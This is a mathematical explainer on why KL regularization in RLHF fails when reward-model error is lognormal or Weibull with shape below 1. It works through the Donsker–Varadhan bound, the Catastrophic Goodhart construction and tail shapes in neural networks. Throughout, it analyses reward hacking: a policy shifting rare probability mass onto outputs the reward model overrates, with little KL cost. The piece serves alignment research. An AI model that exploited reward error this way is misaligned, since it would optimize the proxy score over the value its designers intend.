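# Lognormal, Weibull and other subexponential reward errors: finite moments, no moment-generating function, and the failure of KL regularization

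## Reward error, the KL penalty and how thick a tail can be

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their output. People compare or rate sample answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict those judgments, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model's scores are never exactly right, because its training data are limited and the raters make mistakes. Maximizing these scores can therefore favor answers that the reward model overrates.

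To study this, theorists split the score in two. For an output y, the proxy reward U(y) is the score that training maximizes, the true value V(y) is the quantity that the designers want, and the error X(y) is the difference between them:

U = V + X

If a reward model gives 8 points to a fluent but wrong answer that deserves 3, then the reward U is 8, the true value V is 3 and the error X = U − V is 5. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this decomposition to ask when optimizing U still improves V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

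The effect of reward error depends on more than its average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this error as the gap between a measure and a goal. When the gap follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as the measure rises. When very large gaps are more common, as under a power law, the correlation can become negative. The paper also constructs a case in which over-optimizing the measure drives the goal toward minus infinity, even though the gap has mean zero and the same finite variance at every value of the goal.

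### The base policy and the KL penalty

For a given prompt, a language model's policy is the probability distribution it assigns to possible outputs. The base policy, π0, is this distribution before optimization, and the new policy, π, is the distribution after it. U, V and X are random variables when an output is drawn at random from π0, and their tails and moments are taken under π0 unless another policy is named.

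Training on U alone would shift probability toward outputs that the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why RLHF normally adds a penalty for moving away from π0. The usual measure of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

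The KL divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The ratio π(y)/π0(y) is the density ratio of the output y.

Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and training raises the odd answer to 10%. The density ratios are 0.90/0.99 and 0.10/0.01, so

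KL = 0.90 · log(0.909) + 0.10 · log(10) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

If the odd answer instead has a base probability of one in a million and training raises it to one in a thousand, its density ratio is 1,000, a hundred times larger than before, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats. The divergence is small because the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio and weights it by the new policy's probability of producing the answer, which is still low.

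The training objective combines reward and penalty:

maximize E[U] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E[U] is the mean proxy reward under the new policy and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the strength of the pull toward π0. Return to the first example and let the odd answer score 5 and the ordinary one 0. Leaving the policy alone gives an objective of 0.05. Raising the odd answer to 10% gives 0.5 − 0.144 = 0.356 when β = 1, an improvement, but 0.5 − 0.722 = −0.222 when β = 5. The best policy has a simple form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives: multiply each output's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Here it puts the odd answer at about 60% for β = 1 and 2.7% for β = 5. The calculation is the same whether those 5 points are true value or pure error.

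*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this objective to language models, subtracted β times the log density ratio from each output's score. The average of these penalized scores is exactly the expression above. β was either constant or adjusted during training to hold the divergence near a target. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives the adjustment rule, which raises β when the divergence is above target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2% per step.

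According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026. Many recipes omit it when a program can check the answer, as in much training on reasoning, and no learned reward model is needed. Some recent models trained to act as agents were also trained without one, and Lambert names GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. The guarantees a KL penalty can provide therefore matter mainly for training against learned rewards.

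### Moments, the tail function and the moment-generating function

The k-th moment of a random variable X is E[X^k], the average of its k-th power. The first moment is the mean, and the first two give the variance. The tail function, F̄(x), is the probability that X exceeds x. It falls toward zero as x grows, and the more slowly it falls, the thicker the tail.

The moment-generating function, or MGF, is

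M(t) = E[exp(tX)]

as a function of t. Only positive t matters here, because positive t gives weight to large positive errors. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, M(t) equals 1/(1 − t) when t is below 1 and is infinite from there on. For a standard normal variable it equals exp(t²/2) and is finite everywhere. For some distributions the average is infinite at every positive t, however small, and "no MGF" is shorthand for that case. Since exp(tx) eventually outgrows every power of x, a finite MGF asks more of the upper tail than finite moments do.

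The rescaling factor in exponential tilting is the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, which is the MGF of U at t = 1/β. If that average is infinite, exponential tilting cannot give the best policy.

### Three grades of tail

Tails fall into three grades according to which of these averages are finite.

The lightest grade consists of variables whose tail is exponential or thinner, meaning that F̄(x) ≤ C·exp(−bx) for some positive constants C and b. Normal, exponential and bounded variables are examples. All upper-tail moments of such variables are finite, and their MGF is finite at least for small positive t.

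Power laws, F̄(x) ≈ C·x^(−α), are at the other extreme. Moments of order α and above are infinite, so a power law with α = 3 has a finite variance but an infinite third moment. No power law has an MGF.

Between the two lie distributions whose moments are all finite and which still have no MGF. The simplest is the Weibull distribution with shape k between 0 and 1:

F̄(x) = exp(−(x/λ)^k)

where λ sets the scale. A tail of this form is a stretched exponential. With k = 1 it would be an ordinary exponential, and a smaller k makes it fall more slowly. The lognormal distribution belongs to the same middle grade. A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its tail falls roughly like exp(−(log x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

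The table gives one example of each. The exponential has mean 1, the Weibull has λ = 1 and shape ½, the lognormal has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the power law is x^(−3) for x above 1.

| Distribution | Moments | MGF at positive t | Chance of exceeding 100 | Chance of exceeding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | all finite | finite for t < 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ |
| Weibull, shape ½ | all finite | infinite | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
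| Lognormal | all finite | infinite | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Power law, α = 3 | finite below order 3 | infinite | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

At an error of 100, both middle-grade examples have thicker tails than the power law. The power law's tail becomes the thickest only at larger errors, so the grades describe the far tail and can be a poor guide to moderate errors.

Here, "heavy-tailed" means having no MGF, which includes both the middle grade and the power laws. Some writers reserve the term for distributions with infinite variance, or with at least one infinite moment, so they would not call a lognormal error heavy-tailed.

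### The main result

If the proxy reward has no moment-generating function under the base policy, the objective E[U] − β·KL has no finite maximum, however large β is. Lognormal errors, and Weibull errors with shape below 1, can cause this even though all their moments are finite.

Kwa and colleagues proved the underlying theorem for heavy-tailed rewards with a finite mean. For any chosen reward level and any positive KL divergence, however small, some policy has a mean proxy reward above that level and a divergence below that number. If the tail is light, limiting the divergence also limits the mean reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the failure with a fixed cap on the divergence instead of a penalty, and the attainable reward is still unbounded however tight the cap.

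The theorem concerns the tail of U, but the problem originates in the error X. If X has a heavy upper tail, so does U, unless very low values of the true value V cancel the very large errors. This cannot happen if V has a lower bound or a light lower tail. Kwa and colleagues note that U can be light-tailed when X and V are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice.

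No real language model meets the theorem's condition exactly. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a largest value, every MGF is finite and the penalized problem always has an optimum. However, Kwa and colleagues estimate that the models they tested have more than 10^2000 possible token sequences. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. For a real model, "heavy-tailed" therefore describes the range of rewards that the optimizer can reach, and the practical danger is an optimum at an extremely high proxy reward.

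### "Subexponential" and "sub-Weibull"

The literature uses "subexponential" in two nearly opposite senses. In concentration theory, which studies how closely random quantities stay to their averages, it describes a tail no heavier than exponential. Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, write this condition as P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a·exp(−bx). Townes (2024), in *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions*, calls a variable subexponential exactly when its moment-generating function (MGF) is finite for all t in some interval around 0.

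In the theory of heavy tails, a subexponential distribution has a tail that decays more slowly than an exponential. Under the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, the sum of two independent copies of X exceeds a large x about twice as often as a single copy does. Their examples include lognormal distributions and tails like exp(−x^a), with a between 0 and 1. In work on concentration inequalities, the word instead describes tails that decay at least as fast as an exponential. A normal variable is subexponential only in that sense, and a lognormal variable only in the heavy-tailed sense, which is the one used from here on.

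"Sub-Weibull" is also easy to misread because it only sets an upper bound on the tail. Vladimirova and colleagues call X sub-Weibull with parameter θ if P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a·exp(−b·x^(1/θ)). A variable that satisfies this for one θ satisfies it for every larger θ. A normal variable qualifies at θ = ½, so it also qualifies at θ = 2, as does a Weibull variable of shape ½. Townes shows that bounded variables qualify at every θ. A theorem about "sub-Weibull rewards" therefore covers many rewards for which the KL penalty works well.

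The smallest valid θ describes how thick a tail is. According to Vladimirova and colleagues, θ is the smallest valid value if the k-th root of the k-th absolute moment grows at the same rate as k^θ. Zhang and colleagues use θ for the reciprocal of this quantity, so their θ = ½ is θ = 2 in Vladimirova and colleagues' notation.

Lognormal variables have finite moments of every order, but they are not sub-Weibull for any parameter because their tails eventually exceed every stretched exponential. Zhang and colleagues prove that a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, controls sub-Weibull rewards, but their result does not cover lognormal rewards.

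## Why the KL-penalized problem needs a moment-generating function

A single formula gives the best value that the penalized objective can reach:

sup over π of { E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) } = β · log E0[exp(U/β)]

Here E_π is the average under the new policy π, and E0 is the average under the base policy. The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that no policy's objective exceeds. It equals the maximum when some policy reaches it, and it is infinite when policies can make the objective arbitrarily large. The average on the right is the moment-generating function of U at t = 1/β. The whole equation is called the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

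### Deriving the formula

Suppose first that the normalizer Z = E0[exp(U/β)] is finite. Exponential tilting then produces a proper policy,

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

U(y) = β·log Z + β·log( π*(y)/π0(y) )

Now draw y from any policy π with a finite divergence from π0, average both sides, and subtract β·KL(π‖π0). The π0 terms cancel, which leaves

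E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Since KL(π‖π*) is never negative, no policy can score above β·log Z, and π* attains that score. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015), in *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics*, prove the formula this way for bounded functions.

We can check this against the earlier two-answer example. The odd answer scores 5 and has a base probability of 1%, so with β = 1 the normalizer is 0.99 + 0.01·e⁵ ≈ 2.474 and the best objective is log 2.474 ≈ 0.906. The optimal policy gives the odd answer about 60% of the time. The policy that gives it 10% of the time reached only 0.356, and the shortfall of 0.550 equals its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

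A finite normalizer does not guarantee that a best policy exists. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the extra condition that |U|·exp(U/β) have a finite average under the base policy. For example, if the reward has density proportional to exp(−x)/(1+x)² for positive x and β = 1, tilting cancels the exponential and leaves the density 1/(1+x)², which has an infinite mean. The supremum is finite, but no policy attains it. This happens only at the edge of the range where the MGF is finite. A lognormal or stretched-exponential error has no such range, since the normalizer is already infinite.

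### The infinite case, by truncation

When Z is infinite the derivation above breaks down at its first step, because there is no π* to compare with. Capping the reward gets around this. Let U_n = min(U, n), so that every score above n counts as n. The capped reward has a finite normalizer,

Z_n = E0[exp(U_n/β)] ≤ exp(n/β)

and tilting by it gives a proper policy π_n. Applied to the capped reward, the formula gives

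E_{π_n}[U_n] − β·KL(π_n‖π0) = β·log Z_n

The uncapped proxy reward U is at least as large as U_n on every output, so π_n scores at least β·log Z_n under the original objective.

As the cap rises, exp(U_n/β) increases monotonically to exp(U/β) for each output, so by the monotone convergence theorem Z_n increases to E0[exp(U/β)], which is infinite. The objective at π_n therefore grows without bound, so the formula also holds in the infinite case, with both sides infinite.

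Each policy π_n in this sequence has a finite KL divergence from π0. Its density ratio to π0 is at most exp(n/β)/Z_n, so the divergence is at most n/β − log Z_n. The mean proxy reward under π_n is also finite if it is finite under π0. However, the sequence has no limit that could serve as an optimum.

### What "diverges" means

Calling the penalized problem divergent means that its normalizer is infinite and its objective is unbounded. Because the normalizer is infinite, no tilted policy exists. Because the objective is unbounded, for any number, some policy with finite KL divergence scores higher. Neither fact implies that a training run will crash or produce infinite losses, because both concern the whole set of available policies, and a run may visit only a small part of it.

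Raising β cannot make the normalizer finite. The normalizer is E[exp(tU)] at t = 1/β, and when the reward U has no MGF, this expectation is infinite for every positive t. A larger β only raises the reward at which exp(U/β) starts to outgrow the decay of the tail. If the error is exponential instead, a large enough β gives a finite optimum.

### A fixed KL budget

An idealized version of training toward a target divergence replaces the penalty with a hard limit, KL(P‖π0) ≤ d, where P is the new policy. One might hope that this limit works where a penalty proportional to the divergence fails.

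For light tails it does. Put the error X in place of U and 1/t in place of β in the formula, and rearrange:

E_P[X] ≤ ( d + log E0[exp(tX)] ) / t

This bound holds for every t above 0 and is informative wherever the MGF is finite. It is tightest at the t that minimizes the right-hand side. If X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the right-hand side is d/t + tσ²/2, which reaches its minimum of σ·√(2d) at t = √(2d)/σ. An optimizer can therefore raise the mean error by one standard deviation with a budget of half a nat, and by two with a budget of 2 nats.

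For a small KL budget d, every error whose MGF is finite in an interval around zero behaves much like a normal error. Dupuis and colleagues show that its mean can shift by at most about √(2d) standard deviations, with a correction of order d. The variance sets the size of this shift only when the MGF is finite in such an interval, so the bound does not extend to a lognormal error with the same variance.

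The light-tail bound is also the best possible. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, study the possible error in an average computed from a convenient model instead of the true one. They show that the worst case within a KL budget is an exponentially tilted distribution whose divergence equals the budget. The exceptions occur at the edge of the MGF's range, where a large budget exceeds the divergence of every tilted distribution. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, work out these cases, in which the worst-case mean is still finite but no distribution attains it.

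### With no MGF, every budget fails

The converse follows from the penalized result. Suppose that some budget d above 0 did limit the mean: every policy with divergence at most d has a mean proxy reward of at most B. Let μ0 be the base policy's own mean, and take any policy P whose divergence K is larger than d. Mix it with the base policy, using P a fraction d/K of the time. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture costs at most (d/K)·K = d and its mean cannot exceed B. Writing out the mixture's mean gives

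E_P[U] − μ0 ≤ (B − μ0) · K/d

The mean of any policy could then rise at most in proportion to its divergence. With β = (B − μ0)/d, or any larger number, the penalized objective would be bounded above, and by the formula the MGF would be finite at 1/β. But the reward has no MGF, so no such B exists, however small the budget.

Breuer and Csiszár proved this result for financial losses, as their Proposition 2, eleven years before its use in RLHF. They start from an estimated distribution of the risks that determine a portfolio's profit. Since the estimate may be wrong, they compute the worst expected profit over all distributions within KL divergence k of the estimate. If the loss side has no MGF, the worst expected profit is minus infinity for every k above 0. Changing the sign turns large losses into large rewards and the worst expected profit into the highest expected reward, which gives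 the result for reward maximization.

The proof also shows where the divergence comes from. In terms of rewards, it discards outputs with scores above n or below −m and tilts the distribution of the rest by exp(tU). For any fixed target mean M, however high, the t needed to reach it shrinks to zero as n grows, because a few enormous scores raise the mean. The tilted distribution's divergence from the truncated one is at most t·(M + m), so it also shrinks to zero. Discarding the two ends adds little divergence if m and n are large.

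Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, reach a stronger conclusion for the distributions of interest here. Around a lognormal distribution, or a Weibull distribution with shape below 1, even the smallest KL ball contains distributions with no finite mean. They explain this through the negative logarithm of the base density, which they write φ(x). Under mild conditions, a new distribution has a finite divergence from the base exactly when φ has a finite average under the new distribution. What this requires depends on the base:

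| Base distribution | Growth of φ(x) | What a finite KL divergence requires of the new distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | like x² | a finite second moment |
| Exponential | like x | a finite mean |
| Weibull, shape k below 1 | like x^k | a finite moment of order k |
| Lognormal | like (log x)² | a finite average of (log x)² |

A power law with tail 1/x has an infinite mean, but it meets both of the last two requirements, so its divergence from a lognormal base is finite, though perhaps large. Drawing from the power law with a small enough probability, and from the lognormal otherwise, makes the divergence as small as one likes while the mean stays infinite. Kruse and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is too permissive a measure for worst-case analysis around such models. They were concerned with insurance, finance and solar radiation, where an infinite worst case is merely useless,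 whereas an optimizer searches for the worst case.

### The construction with probability c/t

Kwa and colleagues prove their Theorem 1 by constructing a policy. The construction divides scores into only two regions, those above a threshold t and those at or below it, which makes the policy's KL divergence easy to see.

Shift the scores so that the base mean is 0, and let q = F̄(t) be the base probability of exceeding t. Choose a target c and a threshold t larger than c. The new policy exceeds the threshold with probability

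p = c/t

Multiplying the probability of every output above the threshold by p/q, and that of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − q), changes the total probability above the threshold from q to p. The relative probabilities within each region do not change.

The change moves probability p − q from outputs that average below 0 to outputs that average above t. This raises the mean by more than (p − q)·t = c − t·q. Because the base mean is finite, t·q tends to 0 as t grows, so the new mean is at least c in the limit. Since c was arbitrary, the construction can reach any mean.

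The KL divergence has one part for each region:

KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The part for ordinary outputs, on the right, tends to 0, because p and q both do. The part for extreme outputs is at most p·log(1/q), which equals

c · log(1/F̄(t)) / t

The KL divergence vanishes as t grows if and only if log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t. This holds for a Weibull tail with shape k below 1, where log(1/F̄(t)) grows like t^k, and for a lognormal tail, where it grows roughly like (log t)². For an exponential tail with mean 1, log(1/F̄(t)) equals t and the KL divergence approaches c nats. For a normal tail, the KL divergence grows with t.

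Suppose the new policy makes a rare output much more likely than the base policy does. Each use of that output adds about 14 nats to the KL divergence if its base probability is one in a million, and about 28 if it is one in a trillion. If the one-in-a-trillion output scores a thousand times higher, the new policy can use it a thousand times less often for the same gain, so the total KL divergence falls by a factor of about 500.

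With p = c/t, the mean settles near c as the divergence vanishes, so reaching a higher mean requires a new c. With a slightly larger p, a single sequence can raise the mean without bound while the divergence still vanishes. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with p = t^(−0.8) and a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. For the power law F̄(x) = x^(−3), the same p adds about 6 to the mean at a threshold of 1,000, with a divergence of 0.057 nats. At a threshold of one million, it adds about 24, with a divergence of less than 0.0005 nats.

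Kwa and colleagues define "heavy-tailed" slightly more narrowly than "no MGF", requiring exp(sx)·F̄(x) to tend to infinity for every s above 0. A tail that falls in long, irregular steps can lack an MGF and still fail this test, because the product keeps dipping. Breuer and Csiszár's result also covers such tails, as does the c/t construction if one places the threshold only where the tail is thick. Lognormal and stretched-exponential tails satisfy both definitions.

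The theorem concerns distributions of scores, but a language model generates text token by token. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models in their Theorem 3. They multiply each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions over whole texts equals the divergence between their score distributions. Generating text token by token offers no extra protection, because any distribution over whole texts can be produced by choosing each token given the previous ones, and the token-level divergences along a text add up to the divergence for the whole.

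### Can the true value cancel the error?

A heavy upper tail in the error X makes U heavy-tailed too, unless very low values of V cancel it.

An independent V cannot. For independent variables the MGF of a sum is the product of the MGFs:

E0[exp(tU)] = E0[exp(tV)] · E0[exp(tX)]

The factor for V is positive because it is an average of positive numbers, and the factor for X is infinite, so their product is infinite at every positive t. This holds even if V is usually very negative or has a heavy lower tail.

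If V depends on X, it could in principle cancel X's heavy tail. Let V = W − X, where W is a normal variable. Then the proxy reward U = X + V equals W, which is light-tailed, so the penalized problem has an optimum at every β even though X has no MGF. Here the reward model overrates an answer by 1,000 points only when the answer's true value is about −1,000. The answer therefore gets an ordinary score, and optimizing the proxy reward does not favor it.

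This cancellation is fragile. It requires V to have a heavy lower tail of its own, as an inequality makes clear. Since X = U − V, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E0[exp(sX)] ≤ √( E0[exp(2sU)] · E0[exp(−2sV)] )

If U had an MGF at small positive values and V had a light lower tail, the right-hand side would be finite for small s, and X would have an MGF after all. The cancellation must also be nearly complete. If V = 0 on a random 1% of outputs, chosen independently of the error, then E0[exp(tU)] is at least 0.01·E0[exp(tX)], which is infinite.

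### Existence and what training finds

These results all prove that certain policies exist. Training might never find them, and an optimizer that did exploit the heavy tail could use policies quite different from those in the proof.

Consider a policy that always produces outputs scoring above t, with the base policy's relative probabilities among them. Its KL divergence is log(1/F̄(t)) and its mean reward is above t, so its penalized objective is more than

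t − β·log(1/F̄(t))

For a heavy tail this also grows without limit as t rises, but the divergence goes to infinity rather than to 0 as in the c/t construction. The penalized objective is unbounded in both constructions and does not by itself favor the one with a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome in their own theorem depends on the dynamics of training, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow. A KL budget rules out the high-divergence construction and leaves only policies that exploit rare, extreme scores.

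The next obstacle is search, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy has sampled. An example from Zhang and colleagues helps measure this difficulty. They take n independent Weibull draws with shape below 1 and select the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise select one at random. As n grows, the mean of the selected value increases without limit, but the information that the choice carries about the draws, which is a KL divergence, stays bounded.

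The same construction can be implemented as a policy using best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n from the base policy, so a policy that uses it a fraction c/log n of the time, and otherwise samples from the base policy, has a divergence of at most c nats for any n. For a Weibull reward with shape ½ and scale 1, this policy raises the mean reward by roughly c·log n. With c = 0.1, raising the mean by 10 points would require n to be about 10⁴³, which is far too many draws to run the policy by sampling.

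Training can take less effort than that figure, because the policy changes as it learns. Moderately overrated outputs can become common and lead to worse ones that the base policy would almost never produce. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a few extreme rewards, once sampled, can dominate the gradient estimate and change the policy abruptly. How quickly this happens depends on whether high-scoring outputs resemble one another, which the tail function does not describe.

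Real models have finitely many outputs, so their objective has a maximum. Let U_max be the highest score and q the base probability of the output that earns it. A policy that always produces that output has a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats from the base policy, so the maximum lies between U_max − β·log(1/q) and U_max. With β = 0.1 and an output so unlikely that log(1/q) is 1,000, the maximum is at most 100 points below U_max. If the reward model gave that output a score of 1,000, the maximum would be at least 900, even if every answer the base policy ordinarily produces scored below 10.

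## Lognormal and Weibull errors worked out with numbers

A lognormal error has the form X = exp(μ + σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable. Its density for positive x is

f(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) · exp( −(log x − μ)²/(2σ²) )

The parameter μ sets only the scale, and σ sets the shape. The median error is exp(μ), and adding log 2 to μ doubles every error. Real reward errors can be negative, so a realistic model would subtract a constant from X. This multiplies the MGF by a positive number, so an infinite MGF stays infinite.

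The moments of X come from the MGF of the normal distribution. Since X^n = exp(nμ + nσZ) and E[exp(sZ)] = exp(s²/2),

E[X^n] = exp(nμ + n²σ²/2)

A lognormal error with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a mean of 1.65, a standard deviation of 2.16 and a tenth moment of about 5 × 10²¹.

To see that the MGF is infinite, pick any x. Errors above x contribute at least exp(tx)·F̄(x) to the average E[exp(tX)]. For a lognormal error, the logarithm of this contribution is roughly

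tx − (log x − μ)²/(2σ²)

For any positive t, tx eventually outgrows every multiple of (log x)², so the contribution has no upper limit and the average is infinite. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) gives a similar proof, applying L'Hôpital's rule twice to the ratio of tx to (log x)² to show that the integrand goes to infinity.

The integrand can stay small over a long range before it grows. Take μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 10, so that t = 0.1. The product exp(x/10)·f(x) falls to about 0.0006 near x = 49, then rises to 0.8 at x = 200 and about 5 × 10²⁹ at x = 1,000. A numerical integration that stopped at x = 50 would appear to have converged.

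The average of exp(tX) is finite for negative t, and several numerical methods can compute it. *The Laplace transform of the lognormal distribution* (2018) reports that these methods stop working when t turns positive, if not sooner. It extends the function past that point by analytic continuation, a standard way of continuing a formula outside its original range. The extended function is no longer the average of exp(tX), so it cannot serve as the normalizer in exponential tilting.

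### The Weibull distribution with shape below 1

The Weibull density for positive x is

f(x) = (k/λ)·(x/λ)^(k−1)·exp( −(x/λ)^k )

An equivalent description is X = λ·E^(1/k), where E is exponential with mean 1. With k = ½ and λ = 1, a Weibull error is simply the square of an exponential one. The moments follow at once:

E[X^n] = λ^n·Γ(1 + n/k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and satisfies Γ(1 + m) = m! for whole numbers m. For k = ½ and λ = 1, the n-th moment is (2n)!. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 4.47 and the tenth moment is 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

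The same lower bound settles the MGF. Errors above x contribute at least

exp(tx)·F̄(x) = exp( tx − (x/λ)^k )

and when k is below 1, tx outgrows (x/λ)^k for every positive t. At k = 1 the two terms grow at the same rate, and the MGF is finite for t below 1/λ. Above k = 1 it is finite everywhere. In theory, then, a shape of 0.99 and a shape of 1 fall on opposite sides of the line.

Kruse and colleagues group both distributions with a generalized lognormal distribution, which replaces the squared term in the lognormal's exponent with |log x − μ|^r/(rσ^r). The ordinary lognormal has r = 2, and r = 1 gives a power law. For every r above 1, all moments are finite but the MGF does not exist, so the problem is not specific to the ordinary lognormal.

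### Products of many positive factors

A product of many independent positive factors tends to be approximately lognormal because its logarithm is a sum, and the central limit theorem makes sums of many independent terms approximately normal. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) treat this as the multiplicative central limit theorem in *Multiplicative Processes*. A reward that multiplies many component scores, each off by some random percentage, could therefore have an approximately lognormal error.

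The theorem describes the bulk of the distribution but gives little information about the far tail, which determines whether the MGF is finite. Suppose that each of 20 factors is either 1.5 or 1/1.5 with equal probability. The logarithm of the product has standard deviation 1.81, and a lognormal with that σ fits the middle of the distribution well. The product can't exceed 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, so its MGF is finite everywhere, but the lognormal gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding that value. If the factors are themselves lognormal, the product is exactly lognormal and has no MGF.

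A good lognormal fit to observed errors is therefore weak evidence about the limit, but much better evidence about errors of the size already observed.

### Powers of Gaussian variables

Stretched exponential tails arise when something raises a normal variable to a power. If Z is standard normal, then |Z|^p exceeds x exactly when |Z| exceeds x^(1/p), so

P(|Z|^p > x) ≈ exp( −x^(2/p)/2 )

up to a factor that changes more slowly. The tail has shape 2/p. Squaring gives shape 1, an exponential tail, with an MGF that is finite for t below ½. The KL-penalized problem then has an optimum when β is above 2. Cubing gives shape ⅔, and no β is large enough.

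Raising scores to an odd power, or raising their absolute values to a power and keeping the signs, does not change their order. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way even though only one has a score distribution with an MGF. Best-of-n sampling picks the same answer under both, but a KL-penalized optimizer behaves very differently under each because it depends on the size of the scores. Zhang and colleagues use such a sign-preserving power to make rewards heavy-tailed in their training experiments.

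Multiplying independent variables has nearly the same effect as taking a power. Lin and Stoyanov (2014), in *Moment Determinacy of Powers and Products of Nonnegative Random Variables*, compare the power ξ^n of a nonnegative variable with the product of n independent copies of it. Each moment of the power is at least as large as that of the product. Adding up the terms of the exponential series then gives

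E[exp(c·ξ^n)] ≥ E[exp(c·ξ₁ξ₂⋯ξ_n)]

for positive c, so if the power has an MGF, so does the product. For n = 2 and ξ = |Z|, the square has a tail like exp(−x/2) and the product a tail like exp(−x), apart from slower factors. Both have shape 1, but the penalized problem needs β above 2 for the square and only β above 1 for the product.

The factors need not have the same distribution. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, study variables whose tails lie between two functions of the form exp(−x^k·l(x)), where l changes so slowly that l(cx)/l(x) tends to 1 for every positive c. For independent factors with distributions symmetric about zero, the shape k of the product satisfies

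1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + ⋯ + 1/k_N

A normal variable has shape 2, and a Laplace variable has shape 1 because both its tails are exponential. Their product has shape k, where 1/k = ½ + 1, so k = ⅔. The product has no MGF even though each factor has one, and checking the components of a reward one at a time would miss this.

The rule for sums is simpler. A sum has the smallest shape among its terms. For example, a normal true value plus an error of shape ½ gives a proxy reward of shape ½. The rule also holds for dependent variables if, when one is very large, the others have at least some fixed chance of being nonnegative, and when one is very negative, the others have at least some fixed chance of being nonpositive. This condition excludes the cancelling case V = W − X from the previous section, where a huge error always comes with a very negative true value.

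### Tails in random neural networks

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights. In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018) work out how this repeated multiplication affects tails when the weights are random. They fix the input, draw every weight independently from a normal distribution, and study how a single unit's value varies across draws.

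The smallest valid sub-Weibull parameter in layer ℓ is θ = ℓ/2, which corresponds to a tail shape of 2/ℓ. First-layer units are normal because they are weighted sums of fixed inputs. Second-layer units have exponential tails. From the third layer on, the shape is below 1, so the units have no MGF. The proof uses the k-th root of the k-th absolute moment, which grows like √k for a normal weight. Each layer contributes another factor of √k, so the root grows like k^(ℓ/2) after ℓ layers.

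The result requires an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does (it passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero). Sigmoid and tanh don't meet this requirement because their outputs are bounded. In *Sub-Weibull distributions*, Vladimirova and colleagues illustrate the thickening of the tails with a simulated 100-layer network, comparing layers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100.

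The 2021 paper adds a matching lower bound on the tail for ReLU networks, so their tails do have shape 2/ℓ. Its simulation used four hidden layers of four units each, one fixed input with 10,000 entries and a million draws of the weights. On a plot of log(−log P(X ≥ x)) against log x, a tail of shape k gives a line with slope close to k. By eye, the simulated slopes matched the predicted 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ for layers one to four.

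With suitably scaled weights, each unit's distribution approaches a normal one at any depth as the layers become infinitely wide. At every finite width the far tail still has shape 2/ℓ, but in a very wide network most of the distribution looks normal, and values in the thick part of the tail are very rare.

These theorems don't give the tail of a real reward model's error, because they vary the weights and keep the input fixed, while a trained reward model has fixed weights and scores varying outputs. With fixed weights, a ReLU network's output grows at most linearly with the size of its input, so normally distributed inputs would give tails no thicker than normal at any depth. Gated layers are a possible exception because they multiply one input-dependent value by another, which can thicken tails even with fixed weights.

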